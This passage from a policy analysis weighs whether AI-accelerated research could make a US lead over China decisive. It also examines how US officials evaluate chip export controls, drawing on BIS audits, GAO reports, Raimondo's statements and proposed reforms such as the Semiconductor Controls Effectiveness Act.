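The best-known argument for a decisive lead comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If well-enforced controls kept China from getting those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time. Because those systems could help build even better ones, he thought a temporary lead might turn into "a durable advantage",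 though he said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

Suppose Chinese developers are a year behind American ones, and progress becomes five times as fast once AI can do most of the research. By the time the Chinese reach that point, the Americans have made as much further progress as would have taken five years at the old speed. If Chinese progress then speeds up just as much, China remains a year behind, but a year now makes as much difference as five did before.

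The United States could benefit from this lag by using that year to do something China could not later undo, such as securing American computer networks or building much better weapons. The lag could also grow if China could not speed up as much because it lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers.

Anthropic relies mainly on the second. It argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better methods that make its compute go further. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts now to limit compute and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. By the rough rule above, compute alone would produce a 12-month lead at a ratio of 12, but a 24-month lead would require a ratio of 144, which is far above any ratio in Rhodium's scenarios. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore depends on limiting distillation,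 on the feedback between compute and better methods, or on both.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison makes sense only if three years of AI progress can create as large a military advantage as several centuries of earlier technological progress. Anthropic is more restrained in its own paper, and says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests it has a finish line.

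In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei later proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while continuing to support export controls. If Washington adopted those limits, American companies would give up the process that was supposed to make their lead decisive. The controls would then serve mainly to make an American slowdown safe, which would require China to stay behind for as long as the limits lasted.

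Critics also point to Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they do not show that the argument is wrong. A company that only wanted to keep its lead would also be unlikely to ask for limits on its own research.

### The case for gradual effects

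Jensen Huang and others who want to sell chips to China see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a more detailed argument in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are useful across the whole economy, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

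Ding thinks organisations will be slow to adapt to AI too. He cites an experiment in which three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any of the code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code, and they had to change how their team worked. Such changes would be much harder for a whole army or economy. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the risk that the controls speed up China's chip industry matters more and their benefits matter less.

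A reader of the newsletter objected, fairly, that Ding says little about recursive self-improvement. The history of electricity has no counterpart to it, so we cannot use that history to predict how fast AI will improve. It is more useful for estimating how long people take to use a new technology once they have it. A lead could still be decisive in a narrow field, such as breaking into computers, where an attacker does not have to reorganise an economy first.

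Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. China is stronger than the United States in several of these. A model that designs an excellent drone, for example, does not help much if the other side can build a hundred times as many drones.

It is also unclear how long any lead in models can last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These figures are old by AI standards, and test scores bunch together as they approach the maximum. But the chip controls were already in force when the gap narrowed, so a lead in chips did not by itself keep the models far apart.

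### How quickly is AI speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

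METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was only 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

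Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tasks also had clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Still, the finding supports Amodei's view over the view that nothing unusual is happening. If the whole American frontier has sped up by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.9, a lag of six and a half months now covers as much progress as nine to twelve months did before.

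METR's study is weaker evidence that the lag will grow. It covered one American company, so its results cannot show whether Chinese developers are speeding up by the same amount. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, including American models when they can get access.

A doubling also doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research 20 percent faster, but the next improvement takes 10 percent more work because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 11 and the third about 10, so progress speeds up. If each improvement instead takes 30 percent more work than the last, the three take 12, 13 and about 14 months. AI would still be helping, but progress would slow down. The recent speed-up suggests that AI research is currently more like the first case, though nobody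 knows how long that will last.

The timing of the largest changes is harder to predict. Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 in January 2025, and Anthropic gave 2028 in its May 2026 paper. Ding writes in ChinAI that he has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has consistently heard that AI with general human abilities is two years away.

A forecast date that keeps moving deserves some suspicion, but METR's finding makes an early date easier to believe. A decisive lead might also require only that AI excel at AI research and a few military tasks, which could happen long before AI transforms the whole economy.

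### Which years matter

Rhodium's scenarios suggest when a tactical delay could be enough. If the critical period is 2027 or 2028, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead then, and Chinese factories have little chance to respond before it. If the period is around 2030, the value of enforcement depends much more on how those factories respond. If AI doesn't affect national power until the late 2030s, as Ding's argument allows, nearly every chip now in use will be scrap by then, and China may have its own EUV machines. The controls would then matter mainly through their effects on the two countries' industries.

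Policymakers can decide how strictly to enforce controls without knowing when AI will speed up. Suppose strict enforcement gains 10 points if AI speeds up dramatically before 2030 and loses 2 points if it does not. Enforcement is then worthwhile if the chance of a speedup by then is above about 17 percent, so someone who thinks Ding is probably right could still support strict controls. If the gain were only 3 points, because China would soon catch up or the United States would not use its lead, the chance would have to be above 40 percent.

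A delay can also be useful without any dramatic change in AI. In 2024, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* described buying time as the core of American policy. It argued that slowing China's military modernisation might allow time to strengthen Taiwan's defences and build chip factories in the United States. But it warned against mistaking near-term dominance in chipmaking for long-term success, partly because tanks, missiles and drones mostly use older chips. China can already make many of these older chips, so a ban on advanced ones may do little to delay the weapons that Taiwan would face first.

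## How governments judge their own controls

American law requires officials to consider the effects of an export control before they impose it and to report on them every year afterwards. In practice, officials collect plenty of information about how they run the controls, less about whether the controls keep technology from the rival, and very little about what effects the controls will have in ten years.

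### Criteria before a control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains the main criteria by which the United States judges its export controls. Its *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code allows the government to use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. One purpose of the controls is to preserve American military superiority. Officials must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science and manufacturing, to avoid damaging it.

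Congress did not rank these aims or say how much economic damage a gain in security is worth. Suppose a control costs American companies $5 billion and delays a Chinese weapon by a year. The Act gives officials no way to decide whether the delay is worth the cost. They have to consider the costs but don't have to show that the benefits are larger.

The Act has extra criteria for "emerging and foundational" technologies. The U.S. Code requires officials to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. When they consider individual licences, they must also weigh whether the export would significantly harm the American defence industry, according to Mondaq.

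### Foreign availability and the 2007 review

If a Japanese company sells the same machine as an American one, an American ban may only move the sale to Japan. Officials therefore first check foreign availability, meaning whether the target can buy a comparable item elsewhere. If it can, they can drop the control or persuade the other country to adopt it. The older Export Administration Act favored persuasion, calling foreign availability a "fundamental concern" that the government should try to eliminate through negotiation, according to the U.S. Code (2014). The 2018 Act states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

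The US Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed military uses, American exports and other suppliers for its 2007 rule on sales to the Chinese military. It then dropped 18 of the 77 product types in its draft.

BIS seems to have assessed the market of the time fairly well, since Chinese importers did not make up their losses by buying from other countries. But Liu and colleagues found that the same importers went on to file more patents, a possibility that none of BIS's three questions covered. A foreign-availability test identifies who sells an item today. To judge long-term effects, officials would also have to estimate how soon a Chinese company could make the item, with and without the control.

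The October 2022 chip rules went through a faster and more private review. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says BIS began work on the rules that spring. BIS took technical advice from the Energy Department and consulted a committee of industry and government experts. It then issued the rules in a form that let it enforce them before the public comment period ended.

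Companies complained that they had no chance to point out unintended consequences of the controls. BIS said it gave no advance notice because that would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Both concerns are legitimate. The 2007 review was more careful, but its published draft gave buyers eleven months' warning.

### What officials count after a control

BIS keeps figures on its own work, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) compares two years.

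| Activity | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 |
| Preventive actions and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 |

All of these measure activity. Additions to the Entity List might rise because BIS has become stricter or because more companies are breaking the rules. Licence approvals do not show how many goods reached the buyer. BIS approved more than 879,000 advanced chips for China, and most of them probably never arrived.

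End-use checks can also give some evidence of near-term effect. An officer visits the foreign buyer, either before shipment to see whether the company is genuine or afterwards to see whether it still has the goods and is using them as agreed. Missing goods may have ended up with someone else.

BIS does few post-shipment checks in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 in China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one for every 14,600 of the roughly 9.35 million US exports there in that period. The export total includes goods of every kind, so BIS presumably checks sensitive goods more often than this ratio suggests.

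The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, although its own guidance requires this. Managers learned of the problem from the audit, partly because their computer system could not alert them to overdue checks.

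Penalties are another common measure. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 enforcement agenda takes shape*, thinks several large cases early that year show how aggressively BIS polices its rules. This does not contradict the audit, which covered 2020 to 2024. But a large fine can mean either that enforcement is working or that a company broke the rules extensively before it was caught.

Commerce must also send Congress a report every December. Under the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, the report must review how the controls affected both American scientific and technological leadership and threats to national security. The law doesn't clearly require a study of long-run effects, because each report covers one fiscal year and Congress didn't ask separately what the rival will be able to build.

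Congressional hearings mostly deal with gaps in the rules. At a House hearing in November 2025, witnesses blamed weak allied controls, poor enforcement and a shortage of staff at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Questions about these problems are useful because witnesses can answer them and Congress can act on the answers. Witnesses could only guess what Chinese lithography would look like in 2036 without the controls.

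| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Licensing and penalty figures | Activity |
| End-use checks | Activity, and near-term effect for the few shipments checked |
| Audits | Mostly activity |
| Hearings | Mostly activity and near-term effect |
| Intelligence estimates | The rival's capability, including over the long run, but not how much the controls changed it |

Intelligence estimates come closest to measuring strategic effectiveness. But analysts can disagree by several years about the size of a gap, as they did about the Soviet lag during the Cold War, and they cannot tell from its size what caused it.

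### The audit that left out effectiveness

In a January 2024 letter, Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) asked GAO to study how effective the October 2022 chip controls had been at preventing China from buying advanced chips or developing the capacity to make them.

They then listed five topics: BIS's progress in carrying out the rule, coordination among American agencies, allied help against evasion, the allies' own controls, and companies' difficulties complying. GAO could have covered all five without learning whether the rule changed how many chips China had.

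GAO's finished report explains the chip controls, ten kinds of complaint from companies and the work of seven government departments. In describing its methods, GAO says it "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". BIS issued its next major round of chip controls on the day the report was published.

In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) designated the protection of critical technologies a "high-risk" area of government, partly because officials had no systematic way to tell whether export controls worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Auditors usually compare what an agency did with what it was supposed to do, but nobody had specified how far behind the controls were supposed to keep China.

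### Gina Raimondo's two verdicts

In 2024 Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for BIS as commerce secretary, gave two public assessments of the chip controls that seem to contradict each other.

In April 2024, U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo judged the export controls by the current gap between the best chips each side could get. Huawei had launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while she was visiting China the previous August. Asked about it in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), she said "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good" and that it was "years behind" American ones.

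The gap between Chinese and US chips is weak evidence for Raimondo's conclusion, because Chinese factories were already years behind before the industry-wide controls. Judged by where Washington had hoped to stop China, the controls failed. Huawei's phone used a chip made on a 7 nm process, which Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei's Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) describes as generations ahead of that point.

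Raimondo judged the controls on Russia differently in the same interview. As evidence, she said that Russians had been taking chips out of refrigerators and dishwashers. When the interviewer said that Russia was now getting around the restrictions, she agreed, but said they had still made the war harder to fight. By this standard, controls can succeed by hindering an enemy, even if its weapons output rises.

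In December 2024, during her last weeks in office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories and research, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). She called the controls "speed bumps", although she still thought they were important. This time she judged them by how much they would help decide which country led in the long run, compared with the CHIPS Act.

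The two verdicts are compatible. A speed bump slows a car without changing its destination, so in December she was crediting the controls with tactical but not much strategic effectiveness. She had not changed her mind about the gap either, since she told the Journal that Huawei's phone was "not a very good phone". Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes for CSIS that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

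Each standard also suited the policy she was defending. In April she had to explain a phone that had embarrassed the administration, and in December she was promoting the CHIPS Act shortly before Donald Trump, who had called it a bad deal, returned to office. She may have been right both times. But if the administration had published a standard in 2022, she would have been less free to choose a new one for each interview.

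### Why evaluations favour the short term

Estimating what would have happened without a control gets harder as time passes. A year after the control begins, imports from the year before it are a reasonable baseline. After ten years, new companies, government subsidies and other controls have all affected the outcome, so the old import figures are of little use.

Both sides also withhold information. Chinese chipmakers do not publish their yields, and they have good reason to hide who supplies them. BIS had the inspector general redact some details of the checks that officers never carried out, including the types of goods involved. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren resorted to a statutory power to demand information about enforcement of the AI chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

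Even public data can be hard to use. An older National Academies study reported that the categories on the control list did not match those in American trade statistics. An analyst could see that exports of a broad class of machinery had fallen, but not whether the controlled machines accounted for the decline.

Elections further shorten the period over which governments judge their controls. In 2022, an evaluator might have called the 2019 block on SMIC's EUV machine a failure, because SMIC was still making progress with older machines. By the time the lack of EUV became a serious obstacle, a different president was in office.

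Some rules don't last long enough to evaluate. The AI Diffusion Rule was four months old when the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect, so exporters had to decide how seriously to take it.

BIS has limited capacity for long-term work. GAO found that BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. Officials could not say more about how the bureau had used the plan, because the people involved had left. The officials blamed unpredictable budgets for their reluctance to plan more than a year ahead. The part of BIS that handles licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications rose by about half in the decade to 2023.

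The enforcement staff of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, but from a low base. A 2024 Senate investigation found that BIS had only 11 export control officers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. BIS later asked for 18 more officers and almost 200 enforcement agents as part of a $132 million budget increase (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025)). More officers would help Washington estimate how many goods get past the controls, but would do little to help it predict the state of China's chip industry in the 2030s.

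Companies feel the costs of a control immediately and have good reason to report them. GAO drew on 145 public comments and on interviews with four companies, a lawyer and two industry associations. The commenters and interviewees described lost sales, extra lawyers, and rules so complicated that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Companies can't report the security benefits of a control in the same way, because those include weapons that China failed to build. Long-term losses are also missing from this evidence, since nobody can yet document sales that an American toolmaker might lose in 2035 to a Chinese competitor that the controls helped to create.

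### Is there a full cost-benefit study?

No published government study seems to have weighed the full costs of the chip controls against their benefits. Outside researchers have estimated some of the costs, such as the fall in suppliers' share prices or the research that companies might cut. Greg Stanton, a Democratic congressman from Arizona, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026 that it was time for "a serious assessment" of whether the policy was effective, according to his office's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*.

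Controls are hard to evaluate partly because security is hard to price. To measure the benefits in dollars, analysts would have to estimate the value of delaying a Chinese weapon by a year, and any estimate would be open to dispute. They could instead estimate how many months of delay each control produces per billion dollars of cost, which would at least let officials compare controls.

Defenders of the present system can reply that classified assessments cover what public ones leave out. Commerce may attach a classified annex to its yearly report, and Romney and Hassan wanted GAO to write one if necessary. There are good reasons for secrecy. For example, if the US government published an accurate figure for SMIC's yields, SMIC would look for the source.

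This defence is only partly convincing. Spies may be able to find out what a Chinese factory produces, but no record exists of what it would have produced without controls. The closest substitute would be an internal company plan from before the restrictions, which would show what managers then expected to achieve. Such a plan could be very valuable, though companies' plans are often too optimistic.

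Secret information also doesn't always reach the officials who need it. GAO found that few people at the Defense and Energy departments could open the classified site where BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers, even though both departments help decide on licences. Energy officials sometimes did not know a report existed. They and others occasionally recommended refusing a licence just to start a dispute process in which BIS would have to share more information.

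### Proposed reforms

Stanton and a Republican colleague, Darrell Issa, want a public review of every American chip control on China. Their House bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to write it, working with BIS and the director of national intelligence. For each control, the bureau would have to state the original goal and the effects on China's military, chip industry and AI, and on American companies. If those companies lost sales, it would have to say whether Chinese or allied competitors had gained them. It would also have to list any controls that had failed to constrain China while doing disproportionate harm to American industry.

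The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). Members of both parties evidently thought the existing assessments, secret or not, were insufficient.

This would be a much better evaluation than any the government has published, but it would have two weaknesses. Reviewers would have to judge each control separately, although controls affect one another. A ban on chips, for example, helps Huawei more if SMIC can still buy the machines it needs. Reviewers would also have to estimate the effects of old controls without a record of what anyone had expected to happen. Three broader reforms could make later reviews easier.

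**Stated objectives.** Officials could publish a specific goal with each new control, such as keeping Chinese factories from making 5 nm chips at a commercial yield before 2030. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" is too vague, because any lead could count as success. The main objection is that Beijing would learn from a precise goal what Washington fears most and what it would tolerate. But the rules already contain public technical limits, and Nvidia designed chips to fit just under them, so a published goal might reveal less than it seems. Officials could also give Congress a confidential version. Another objection is that vague goals help officials support a control together when they disagree about its purpose.

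Governments could set review dates, so that a control lapses unless officials justify renewing it. This would help with the Cold War problem of control lists that were easy to lengthen but hard to shorten. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date. The history of those earlier laws is discouraging, though, because when the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents kept its regulations in force with executive orders.

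A deadline would also give companies and foreign governments a date to lobby around. A review after two years would favour controls that work quickly, such as bans on chips, over controls on machines, which take longer to reach full effect. Officials could check for leakage and unexpected costs after two years and schedule another review after eight. A possible expiry date might also discourage Chinese toolmakers from investing, unless Beijing guaranteed them customers.

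**Indicators fixed in advance.** Officials could choose their measures before a control begins and record forecasts of what will happen with and without it. Suppose forecasters expect a Chinese factory to master a process in year 4 without the control and in year 8 with it, and the factory does so in year 7. The estimated delay is then

7 − 4 = 3 years.

Forecasters' other predictions can help correct errors in this one. If they also made predictions about uncontrolled Chinese industries, and those industries reached their milestones a year earlier than predicted, the forecasters were probably underestimating Chinese companies. The factory might then have succeeded in year 3 without the control, and the estimated delay would be 4 years. This is still a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, but it would not come from people who already know the result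 and may have a policy to defend.

A rival can hide or manipulate an indicator that a government uses to judge its controls, and technical change can make one obsolete. A density target set in 2022, for example, would not have distinguished shrinking transistors from stacking them. Using several indicators would help, especially if independent engineers could check some of them by taking chips apart.

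Any evaluator will also need information from people with an interest in the result. BIS would be judging its own work. Stanton says no assessment is possible without the semiconductor industry, whose companies see firsthand how their Chinese customers respond. He is probably right, but those companies lose sales because of the controls. His bill would also have the reviewers consult academics and think tanks, though some think tanks take money from the same companies.
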